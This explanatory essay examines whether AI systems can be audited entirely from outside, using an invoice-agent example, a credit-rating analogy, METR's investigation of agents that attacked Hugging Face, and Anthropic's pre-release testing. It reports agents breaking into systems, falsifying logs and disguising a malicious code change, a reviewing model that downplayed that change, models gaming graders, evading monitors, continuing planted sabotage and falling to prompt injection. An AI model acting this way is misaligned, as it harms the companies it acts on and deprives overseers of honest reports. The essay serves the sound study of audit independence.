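# Can AI systems be verified entirely from outside? The question of a complete external substrate

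## What would verifying an AI system wholly from outside mean?

In an AI audit, someone examines an AI system and must reach a conclusion about it that they can defend to others, such as a regulator, a customer or an insurer. Laws in New York City, California and the European Union already require audits or related assessments of some systems, as Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). An auditor works with tools, records, computers, reference facts and other people. AI systems now supply some of these, and sometimes the system supplying them is closely related to the one being audited. It is an open question whether an auditor could make everything they rely on independent of the audited system.

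Suppose a company handles its invoices with an AI agent, an AI system that acts through software tools with little supervision. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery receipt, then either passes it for payment or flags it. At the end of the year, the company asks an auditor whether the agent did what appears in its logs. The logs run to millions of lines, so the auditor gives them to an AI model, which returns a summary listing forty doubtful payments. The auditor reads the summary, checks a few dozen log entries by hand and signs off. That approval depends on the logs and the model's summary as well as the auditor's own judgement.

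| What the answer rests on | Could the agent, or a system of the same origin, have had a hand in it? |
|---|---|
| The logs | Yes, if the agent writes them itself or can reach the place where they sit. |
| The model that reads the logs | Yes, if it belongs to the agent's model family. It then learned from much the same data and may overlook the same things. |
| The software that fetches the logs | Often. If the agent reads its invoices through the same connector, one fault affects both. |
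| The computers | Not normally the agent, though its developer or hosting company could alter them, and so could an agent that escaped its confines. |
| The facts for comparison | In part. The agent may have updated the supplier records. A receipt that a clerk signed at the loading bay is harder for it to touch. |
| The people | Less obviously. The auditor formed a view from a summary that a model wrote, and whoever set up the agent may also have decided what counts as an error. |

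Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (fragments of words) long. This was too much to read in six days, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. Instances of that same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack.

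The agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. They did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They did find that its write-ups tended to favor whichever agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive.

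### The terms

The auditee is the AI system under audit, and the developer is the company that built it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards set in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation within an audit. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, while evaluation measures or characterises a system's properties. The invoice company wants verification because it has a specific claim (the logs) and wants to know whether to believe it.

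"Substrate" is harder to define because two recent papers use it differently. Ortulanu (2026), in *A Category-Level Failure Mode Not Captured by Distribution Metrics*, uses it to cover where a system's training data came from, the history of the feedback that shaped it, how developers optimised its model family, and the habits of thought common to the community that evaluates it. Two systems share a substrate if they overlap enough on any one of these to make matching judgements likely. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use it to mean the technical components on which a system's behaviour depends and whose failures it inherits. These include the underlying model, its fine-tuning data, tools, connectors, safety filters and hosting.

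The two definitions give different results for some real cases. A human expert who rechecks the invoices by hand shares none of the components on Ghanem and Al-Bander's list, but on Ortulanu's view may still share a substrate with the auditee, having learned from the same textbooks and research methods as the people who built it. Two unrelated models that run in one data centre share a component under Ghanem and Al-Bander's definition, but nothing that Ortulanu counts.

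An auditor has reason to worry about both kinds of overlap, and about some things on neither list, such as a wrong delivery date in the reference data. The wider sense of "substrate" is therefore more useful here, and it applies to the check instead of the system. The substrate of a check is everything the check depends on, including models, software, hardware, data, records, reference facts and people. A part of that substrate is external if neither the auditee nor any system that shares its origin made, trained, shaped or could alter it.

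This is a stricter meaning of "external" than auditors usually intend. In the ordinary usage that Verma and colleagues describe, a company's own staff carry out an internal audit and a third party carries out an external one. An outside firm that reads the invoice logs with a model from the agent's own family has done an external audit in that sense, even though its most important tool is not external. Much of the field has yet to meet even the ordinary standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI systems fit together with other systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over half specified no auditor role. About two thirds of the audits in the review were concepts or proposals, though, so the finding is better evidence of how people design AI audits than of how they conduct them.

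A partial channel is a source of evidence that is external in some respects, or for some properties only. Ortulanu sketches three:

- measurements of the physical world, such as clinical outcomes set against a model's diagnoses
- hardware that vouches for which software produced an output
- cryptographic proof that a human wrote a given text

In the invoice case, the bank statement is a partial channel. The agent cannot rewrite it, but it shows only that the money left the account, not why.

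The last term, the trusted base, means the components that must work correctly before anyone has reason to believe a check's result. Ghanem and Al-Bander are unusually open about theirs. Their scheme for grading an auditor's independence assumes that nobody has compromised either the hardware that anchors the evidence or the outside witness to the records, that the parties do not collude through hidden channels, and that vendors are truthful when they disclose what their systems descend from. Every check has a trusted base, and a complete external substrate would still have one, but all of it would be beyond the influence of the auditee and its relatives.

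### Three demands in one word

A "complete" external check must meet three requirements. No part of it may come from the audited system or related systems. It must cover every property that the audit has to settle. And it must be fast enough that the answer still matters when it arrives. A check can easily meet some of these requirements and fail others.

Suppose the auditor replaces the AI model with a short program that matches invoices against orders and receipts. The program shares no training data or model with the agent, and it can check a year of invoices in minutes. It will find a payment with no matching delivery. But if the agent was also sending the company's price lists to a competitor, the program will report no problems, because its author never thought to check for that. Ghanem and Al-Bander rate such hand-written checkers as the most separate on their scale, and add that separateness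 has no bearing on how much the checkers cover.

Records have the same weakness. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of 3,413 public web addresses by a firm that provides verification tools. The firm excluded 82 of them because its readings might have been incomplete, and 74 of those had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its tool would read. A digital fingerprint of such a reading is correct, and nobody has tampered with the reading, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page. A record's coverage (what it is about) is therefore separate from its integrity (whether anyone has altered it).

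Now suppose the auditor keeps the AI model and runs it continuously to read every log entry as the agent writes it. Speed is no longer a problem, and coverage is wide. But if the model is from the same family as the agent, the check fails the first demand, and a trick that fooled the agent may well fool the model too.

Or the auditor could send people to telephone every supplier, count the stock and collect the bank's own statements. That is about as separate from the agent as a check can get, and it could cover a great deal, but it would take months. By then the money has gone and the developer may have replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or how people use it can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A second note, *The Audit Asymmetry Problem* (Ortulanu, 2026), argues that speed is the demand good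 governance can do least about. Rules can keep auditor and developer apart, and careful design can give the auditor better categories, but neither makes the auditor's instruments faster.

The Hugging Face investigation was fast, but it fell short on the other two counts. The agents under investigation included copies of the model that read the transcripts, and the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board they had used to coordinate. METR judged that the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, so the researchers accepted the shared origin for the sake of speed.

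Two complications affect how strictly to read these demands. The first is that Ortulanu asks only for the least separation that the task requires, because an auditor with nothing in common with the auditee may be unable to understand the auditee's output. METR's researchers met a version of this problem when the agents' messages to one another were hard for a human to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. The second is that coverage depends on the question. An auditor who cannot answer the original question can quietly substitute an easier one and cover that fully. Ortulanu calls this task contraction, and thinks that institutions under pressure to produce verdicts will drift towards it even if no one intends to conceal anything. A complete check of a trivial property is easy to build, so "complete" has to refer to the question that people originally needed answered.

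### An external checker and external access

Much of the public argument about AI audits concerns access, meaning how much of a model an auditor may see. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internals, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training. Access is separate from independence, and an outside auditor does not become less independent by reading the weights.

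Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. Queries and size mattered more than access for estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. In a test of whether language models were lying, the first hidden layer that the auditor could see was crucial, but further layers were not. The study did not vary where the auditor's tools came from, and did not need to, because the researchers controlled everything the auditing networks saw.

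A real auditor seldom has that control. The developer usually supplies the internal readings along with everything else, and Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that material someone could have fabricated is weak evidence, even when the auditor has full access to it. The Hugging Face investigators had the agents' raw reasoning, which outsiders rarely get, but all of it reached them through OpenAI. OpenAI also kept the right to redact non-public information from their report.

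In practice, access and independence often conflict. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a few evaluators who work inside a company and see a great deal to many third parties with more independence but less access. *Position* (2026), a paper on the safety claims that governance now demands, uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that the accepted evidence requires and the access that an independent verifier can routinely obtain. Closing that gap would help auditors a good deal, but it would not resolve the question of a separate substrate. For example, anyone can download and inspect the published weights of an open-weight model, but Ortulanu observes that thousands of inspectors with the same training and methods are not thousands of independent checks.

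### Three answers

In the first note, Ortulanu names the problem "the complete external substrate", argues that evaluation from within a shared substrate can fail without anyone noticing, and sets out conditions that an outside check would have to meet. Ortulanu does not claim to know whether anything could meet all of them, or what it would consist of. The second note proposes no complete instrument either. Other writers, mostly with different questions in mind, have given reasons for three broad answers.

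One view is that verifying an AI system wholly from outside is impossible. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a fully general AI infallibly, completely and tractably, and that using a second such AI to supervise the first only repeats the problem one level up. This argument is about universal guarantees. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also derives a limit on what any fixed verifier can certify, but allows for certifying individual cases that come with their own proofs.

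Another claim is that people could build a complete external substrate, or something close to it, given time and money. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which calls for several audit teams "with no shared dependencies", hardware checks and continuous monitoring. They consider this level infeasible today and suggest late 2027 as a possible date if serious investment starts soon, but they don't promise an absolute guarantee even then.

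The third answer is that nobody needs a complete external substrate, either because AI systems will learn to check their own work or because weaker assurance is enough for most purposes. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) rejects the first reason, arguing that a model checking itself will miss the errors it makes consistently. The second reason has more support. Brundage and colleagues recommend only the lowest of their four assurance levels as a baseline for advanced AI in general, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading companies, though they expect that some future systems will warrant the highest.

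## Why might a check from inside fail unnoticed?

If the invoice auditor's model misreads a date, anyone who opens the log can see the mistake. Ortulanu worries about a fault that is harder to see, in which an audit's labels stay in place but stop separating good cases from bad ones. He makes this argument in the single-author note that named the problem of the complete external substrate, published on his own website in April 2026. The note reports no experiments, and its main evidence is an analogy with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, so the argument depends heavily on whether that history is right.

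Every label hides differences. "Approved" covers thousands of unlike invoices, which is why it is useful. Ortulanu argues that a label works only while something outside the labelled items fixes its meaning, and he names three conditions that together destroy it:

- **Self-reference.** The items influence the definition of the label. The invoice agent learns what a normal invoice looks like from invoices that it approved earlier.
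- **Anchor drift.** No independent reference is left to correct the label. Nobody compares approvals with deliveries any more.
- **Proxy displacement.** A question about the label replaces the question about the item. Managers stop asking whether the supplier delivered the goods, and ask whether the invoice is approved.

Once all three hold, agreement within the system looks just like accuracy. The agent approves an invoice, the checking model agrees and the reported error rate stays low. Ordinary monitoring may not help, because it tracks changes in the mix of cases, such as a sudden jump in flagged invoices, and the mix can stay steady while the label loses its meaning. The three conditions don't have to affect the same label. They can be spread across training data, tests and feedback, as long as each of these feeds the others.

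### The AAA rating

AAA is the grade that credit rating agencies give to the safest debts. Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first and the top tranche last. Tranches near the bottom, often rated BBB, were hard to sell, so banks pooled them again into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and cut those into tranches too. The agencies rated most of this repackaged debt AAA.

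Whether it deserved that grade depended on correlation, meaning how strongly the debts tended to fail together. The Gaussian copula is a family of models for estimating the losses on such a pool. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace it to the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek, who solved a simple case for a very large pool of similar loans. If each loan has a probability p of default, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' assets, then the chance that the share of loans in default (L) is no more than x is:

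P(L ≤ x) = N[ (√(1 − ρ) · N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √ρ ]

Here N is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose each loan has a 2% chance of default, and a senior tranche loses money only if more than 30% of the loans default. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives this a probability of about 0.16%. With a correlation of 0.8, the probability is about 2.1%, thirteen times as high, although the expected loss on the whole pool is the same.

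According to Ortulanu, all three conditions held by 2006. CDO issuance had reached about $520 billion and lenders relaxed their standards to supply it, so the rated products were changing the mortgages they were built from. The model's correlations came from market prices that the model was also helping to produce. Investors checked whether a security was rated AAA instead of how risky its mortgages were. When house prices fell across the United States, many mortgages defaulted together, although the model had treated their defaults as independent.

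### What the historians found

Proxy displacement is the best-supported explanation. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, cites a survey in which 74% of American fund managers worked under a minimum-rating rule. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, found that market participants had in effect outsourced the analysis of mortgage CDOs to the rating agencies. In 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed these CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare because the firm had no model of its own.

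Self-reference is plausible but less certain. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, describes CDOs as a new source of demand for lower-rated mortgage tranches. MacKenzie quotes an estimate that they were buying about 90% of new BBB tranches by 2006, and they displaced investors who had traditionally examined the mortgages carefully. He still calls the effect on lending a hypothesis, because house prices and other sources of cheap credit also mattered. Ortulanu cites MacKenzie and Spears for the claim that CDOs reshaped the mortgage market, but the article he cites is about how banks developed the models, and a companion article covers the crisis.

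His account of anchor drift does not fit the rating agencies. Investment banks did take correlations from market prices, mainly for CDOs built on company debt, and their losses on those were survivable. The agencies rated mortgage CDOs using past default records and correlations that were largely a matter of judgement. Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same type, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry. So the agencies did have a reference outside the CDO market, but it came from years when house prices rose almost continuously. Standard & Poor's model assumed that about 0.5% of BBB mortgage securities would default within three years. Of those issued between 2005 and 2007, 56% had defaulted by July 2009. An external anchor can be badly wrong, so being external does not by itself make a check reliable.

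Ortulanu also writes that no improvement in credit risk modelling could have resolved the collapse, and that recognition came from outsiders such as academics, journalists and a few dissenting investors. But according to MacKenzie's interviews, in about 2006 some CDO specialists at one rating agency applied Vasicek's model, the oldest and simplest of the family, to the mortgages themselves. They simulated losses on the mortgage pools, counted how often pairs of BBB tranches failed together, and found a correlation of around 0.8. They never wrote it up, because mortgage CDOs were not their responsibility at the time and they knew their method was crude.

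Their result differed from the official figure because the agencies rated mortgage CDOs in two steps. One group rated the mortgage securities, then another used those ratings to rate the CDO, and both gave credit for diversification. But spreading the mortgage pools across many regions had already removed most of the local risk. The main remaining risk was a national fall in house prices, which pooling a second time hardly reduces. The agencies avoided this mistake with CDOs made from CDOs of company debt, a market that stayed comparatively small. A single group rated those and analysed the underlying company debts directly.

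In this case, a check from inside worked when somebody ran it on the raw material. The agency failed to act on the result because of how it divided the work. An AI auditor could learn from this to read the logs before trusting a rating of a summary of them, which takes less work to apply than the lesson Ortulanu draws.

### Who paid for the ratings

Incentives also contributed to the failure. Since 1970, issuers of securities have paid the agencies to rate them, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by a US Senate subcommittee. The subcommittee found that accurate ratings of risky mortgage products would have reduced the agencies' profits, and that analysts at Moody's and Standard & Poor's knew the risks were rising.

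In a second note, Ortulanu argues that better incentives would not have fixed the ratings. Until about 2004, Moody's main method reduced the whole pattern of correlation to one "diversity score", and even an honest analyst using that score would have missed the differences it left out. The argument has some merit, since Standard & Poor's figure of 0.3 looked cautious at the time. One estimate from the 1995–2002 record had put the correlation of losses between mortgage pools at only 0.06.

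But the analysts did not always follow their models. Griffin and Tang examined one agency's adjustments to its model and calculated that if it had kept to the model and its default standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average. The model was poor, and the agency then overrode it in the issuers' favour. An independent payer might have prevented the override without improving the model.

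### From mortgages to models

Ortulanu sees each of his three conditions developing in AI. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, text that other models generated. They filter it for quality and factual consistency, but these filters do not trace its origins. "Training data" therefore comes to include the output of the systems it is supposed to train, which is self-reference.

Anchor drift appears in testing. Developers use AI models to grade other models' answers, write test cases and probe for weaknesses, and these models often share training data with the ones they test. Ortulanu doubts that tests made by people are a clean alternative. The test writers' work is already in the training data, and earlier chatbots have shaped the tastes of the volunteers who compare new ones.

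His example of proxy displacement is the reward model. Developers collect human ratings of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the original model to get high predicted ratings. Some methods replace much of the human rating with a model's critiques. Answers end up being judged by the reward model's score instead of by whether people would approve of them.

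These practices exist, but the note does not measure how far any of them has gone. It also treats descent from a model as enough to show that data carries no outside information. A synthetic solution to a mathematics problem carries some if an independent program has checked it, even though a model wrote every line. Ortulanu accepts that if he has overstated the convergence, the analogy with 2008 weakens in proportion.

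The second note adds a reason why the AI version might last longer. Mortgage defaults eventually exposed the ratings, and Ortulanu calls this an external bill. If one model judges another model's account of something, no bill need ever arrive. That seems right for a vague quality such as helpfulness, and less so for agents that act in the world, since a company notices when an agent breaks into its systems or pays a fraudster. He suggests three warning signs:

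- benchmarks on which every model scores near the top, while independent verification gets harder
- AI judges that agree closely about an ever narrower question
- a growing gap between test results and what happens outside

The first two signs could also appear when models are getting better, so the gap is the most informative of the three. Measuring it already requires evidence from outside.

### Three requirements that pull against each other

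Ortulanu derives his remedy by reversing each failure condition. To prevent self-reference, he requires provenance independence, meaning that the audit instrument must come from a different line of training or construction than the system it audits.

To counter anchor drift, Ortulanu requires external anchoring, a reference that the audited systems had no part in producing. He adds that opposed incentives must protect this reference, so the auditor's success must be independent of the auditee's, or even opposed to it. Benchmarks lack this protection. A benchmark gains citations and influence as models improve on it, but people tend to assume it is badly designed if every leading model fails it. Ortulanu compares the effect to issuer-paid ratings, although no developer pays for the result directly.

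He requires speed parity to guard against proxy displacement. The audit must keep up with errors as they accumulate. When it cannot, people stop checking how the system is performing now and rely on whether somebody approved it before release.

He thinks that each pair of requirements conflicts. Courts, regulators and physical measurements have a separate origin but are slow, while AI auditors are fast but share the auditee's origin. An auditor with strongly opposed incentives usually needs legal authority, which operates on its own timetable. The conflict between separate origin and a secure anchor is less obvious. An auditor from another organisation may still belong to the same research community as the developer and depend on it for reputation, so its judgement can drift towards the developer's even if the developer doesn't pay it.

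Ortulanu considers three kinds of automation that might avoid the conflict over speed because they do not use machine learning: formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification), direct analysis of a model's weights, and hand-written symbolic rules. He finds each too limited for the open-ended behaviour of a leading model, but he says this applies to present methods and concedes that progress in machine-checked proof could weaken his argument.

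He then reads four existing approaches as different ways of paying for what they achieve.

| Approach | What Ortulanu thinks it secures | What he thinks it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluation institutes | Partly separate origin and a fairly strong anchor | Speed, because assessments take weeks or months |
| Interpretability (study of a model's internal workings) | Speed, because the tools are themselves programs | Separate origin, because the tools come out of the models they examine |
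| Open weights | Many inspectors outside the developer's control | Separate origin, because the inspectors share training and methods |
| Cryptographic proof of a model's computation | A record that nobody can quietly alter | Independent judgement, because a proof can certify a wrong answer |

The last row is the most convincing. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's weights, but if the model is consistently wrong, its outputs will still pass the check. The verdict on interpretability is harder to accept in full. Researchers train some of these tools on the internal activity of the model under study, so those tools are not external, but this does not show that they have the same blind spots as the model. The tools' speed may also be overstated, since people still have to work out what their output means.

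### How much of the argument holds

Ortulanu bases the claim that better tools cannot fix the problem from inside on an idea from engineering. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every communication channel has a maximum rate of reliable transmission, which no encoding can exceed. Ortulanu proposes a similar limit for audits. When auditor and auditee share an origin, their errors are correlated, and as the overlap becomes nearly complete, the auditor's signal falls toward zero relative to the noise. In this account, better tools made from the same materials cannot raise the limit.

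He concedes that this is an analogy. Shannon's limit follows from a defined channel with measurable noise, and the note defines neither. The second note also cites theorems by Rice and Gödel, but again only to suggest what form a limit might take. The extreme case also looks too strong if taken literally. The specialists found the correlation of 0.8 using their own agency's ratings and a model from the same family. Two identical models can likewise catch each other's random errors, but neither will notice their consistent ones.

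Most real auditors are far from overlapping completely with the systems they audit. Ortulanu admits that he cannot say how different two origins must be, or in which respects, before an audit is independent enough. This matters more than he allows, because he counts two systems as sharing a substrate if they overlap sufficiently in just one respect. Without a threshold, an auditor cannot use the argument to decide whether a rival company's model is acceptable or useless. Researchers can measure how often two models make the same mistake, which would let them treat independence as a matter of degree.

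He also admits that the crisis shows only that such a failure can happen, not that AI will follow the same course. A single disaster, chosen because it was a disaster, is weak evidence of how often labels survive under the same conditions.

Ortulanu is less convincing when he says that AI safety researchers have trouble seeing the problem because they regard safety as a technical matter. Two months before his note appeared, the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) had already reported a growing body of work on the competence, bias and reliability of the people and models that judge AI systems. His second note draws on research from within the field showing that AI judges favour their own output. Ortulanu could answer that finding a biased judge is different from finding that a whole category has lost its meaning, but researchers are evidently able to ask whether their instruments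 work.

The most serious gap is in the step from three failure conditions to three requirements. Ortulanu acknowledges that he has not proved his list to be the only possible one or the shortest, and that two of the requirements might entail the third. But he also says that a label fails when all three conditions hold together. If failure needs all three, an audit that removes any one of them should prevent it without meeting three conflicting demands at once. He could reply that a single repair would not last, because an isolated anchor drifts back once reputations depend on it. That may be true, but one financial crisis is not enough to establish a claim about how institutions behave over time. If the claim is false, a slow audit with a sound outside reference could prevent this kind of failure without being complete.

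## How separate are today's audits from what they examine?

An auditor can have one of three kinds of independence without having the others. Principal independence means that the developer neither controls nor pays the auditor. Substrate independence means that the auditor and auditee share no component, such as an underlying model, that would make both fail together. Evidence independence means that neither the auditee, nor its operator, nor the company hosting it could have altered the evidence undetected. In 2026, METR and Anthropic published enough detail to judge real audits on all three counts. METR described how it investigated the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic described how it tested its Claude models before release.

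### Who controls the auditor

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic thanks several outside testers but notes that it ran most of the evaluations itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, explains how the company used such tests to decide which safety standard to apply. Internal teams looked for dangerous abilities, and another internal team criticised their findings. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then made the decision after consulting outside experts.

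One part of that decision was close. Opus 4.6 did so well on benchmarks of automated AI research that the scores alone could no longer rule out a higher level of risk. Anthropic relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of its staff. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher or engineer at the company using supporting software that was available or expected soon, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful software. The respondents knew the work well, but they were judging their employer's product shortly before its release.

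Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated from outside OpenAI, working with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had to reconstruct how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and why about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models and estimates that it spent about $400,000 worth in six days. The work could not have gone ahead in that form without the credits. It also depended on OpenAI raising the limit on how fast the investigators could use its models, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

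OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, June 26 to July 13. These dates excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and most of the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled questions METR had already published as a guide to investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour.

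The agreement left out three questions from METR's guide: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. These are arguably the more important questions for anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model. Ortulanu's worry about task contraction was that nobody would notice a narrower question being substituted, but METR at least listed what it had not examined, so readers can see the substitution here.

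OpenAI had the right to redact the report, but METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the main model in the attack. METR states at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This gives readers some protection, because METR could have used the statement to warn them of a serious disagreement.

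METR still faced less formal pressure. OpenAI commented on drafts, and in response METR corrected errors and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies. It also knew that a harsh experience for OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and it admits that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Refusing a fee doesn't remove this pressure, because developers can still refuse the next investigation.

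### The auditor's tools

Alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort the agents' messages by project. Sol's cybersecurity filters initially hindered the investigation, and the investigators needed OpenAI to give them unfiltered access.

METR describes its assistants as "often-unreliable AI agents". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. METR had the model run twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, but did not have time to take in much of the analysis from three of them.

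Many of these mistakes had nothing to do with shared origin. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them, and another company's model might have made them too. The case of the malicious code change that Sol had described too mildly is more worrying. When METR asked another analysis agent to review it, the agent suggested that the first review might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. The second review, which came from the same source, was therefore further from METR's own reading than the first. METR found no sign that either agent was misleading it on purpose, and a single case cannot show how often this happens, but the result is what one would expect if both reviewers had the same bias.

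Using a rival company's model would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. METR instead accepted the risk and disclosed it, even though it suspected that reading about agents cooperating might make Sol more inclined to side with the agents it was investigating.

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company recognises that a model with bad aims could use such work to influence its own test results. It thinks the risk was not significant in this case because it believes models trained under its current practices are unlikely to have dangerous and coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

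The second reason is partly circular if any of the tests for bad goals ran on software that the model had helped to repair. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two private organisations, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, also tested the model, which reduces the circularity somewhat. But Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing. This does not suggest that the model interfered with its own evaluation, but it makes a lack of evidence less reassuring.

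Anthropic expects the problem to grow as models improve and schedules stay tight, because teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Even a model without bad aims could cause trouble this way, since an ordinary bug can also distort a score. In February and March 2026, Anthropic corrected several published results for Opus 4.6 after an improved detector found cheating that the original had missed. The corrections were at most a quarter of a percentage point, and nothing indicates that the model caused the errors. But the corrections show that faults in evaluation software can go unnoticed until after publication.

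By the time of Opus 4.8, models from the same family were working at nearly every stage of the alignment assessment, which looks for harmful or deceptive tendencies. Opus 4.7 is Opus 4.8's direct predecessor, and Mythos Preview is a more capable Anthropic model.

| Task in the Opus 4.8 assessment | Model that did it |
|---|---|
| Summarise and screen several hundred thousand transcripts from training | Opus 4.7 |
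| Probe the model's behaviour in about 2,600 test sessions, and score the results | Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training |
| Score how well the model followed Anthropic's written principles, on 15 measures | Opus 4.7 |
| Compare the draft assessment with the company's internal discussions | Mythos Preview |

Anthropic reports that human experts also spent over a hundred hours on the assessment. Staff read hundreds or thousands of transcripts and wrote most of the scenario descriptions for the test sessions by hand. But the assessment produced tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so most were read only by an AI.

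This arrangement did produce unwelcome findings. Opus 4.7's screening helped show that in roughly one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 tried to work out what would please a grader, even where this conflicted with the purpose of the task. Mythos Preview's review of the draft pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this. The two models that ran the test sessions generally agreed, and choosing one over the other never reversed a significant comparison between the tested models. Their agreement makes it less likely that the results depend on one model's quirks, but is weaker evidence against errors that all Claude models share.

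The best check on such errors came from outside. Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute compared models from several developers using Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic had released. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 conducted the conversations and, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the results. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was the best-behaved publicly accessible model on nearly all of the six measures. The result was therefore still favourable with a different operator and partly different judges. However, this test had only about a quarter as many scenarios and gave the model no real software tools. One of the judges was still a Claude model, and the published scores are averages, which could hide disagreement between the judges.

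The UK AI Security Institute also gave an early version of Opus 4.8 a chance to sabotage AI safety research. The model never did so spontaneously. When testers planted the start of a sabotage attempt in its history, Opus 4.8 continued it 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview. The institute cautions that it tested few scenarios and that the planted histories were artificial. Even so, the Mythos Preview figure matters because Anthropic used that model both to investigate Opus 4.8 and to review the written assessment. There is no evidence that it sabotaged either task.

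Human testers can also reveal when an automated test has become too easy. In an earlier automated test, instructions hidden on a web page almost never took control of Opus 4.8. Anthropic then had professional attackers look for new weaknesses in 129 more complex settings. With extra safeguards switched off and the model reasoning at length, at least one attack succeeded in 62.8% of them. The safeguards reduced this to 3.9%. Harder settings and human ingenuity could both have contributed to the higher success rate, and their effects can't be separated here, but the earlier low score was clearly a poor guide to the harder cases.

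### Where the evidence comes from

METR could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems and had to ask for it. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much this selection left out, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board on their second visit and looked for the agents that had written them.

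Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. METR found the writers of only three of these in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated this check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. Until then, the investigators had been studying a minority of the evidence, which the company under investigation had selected.

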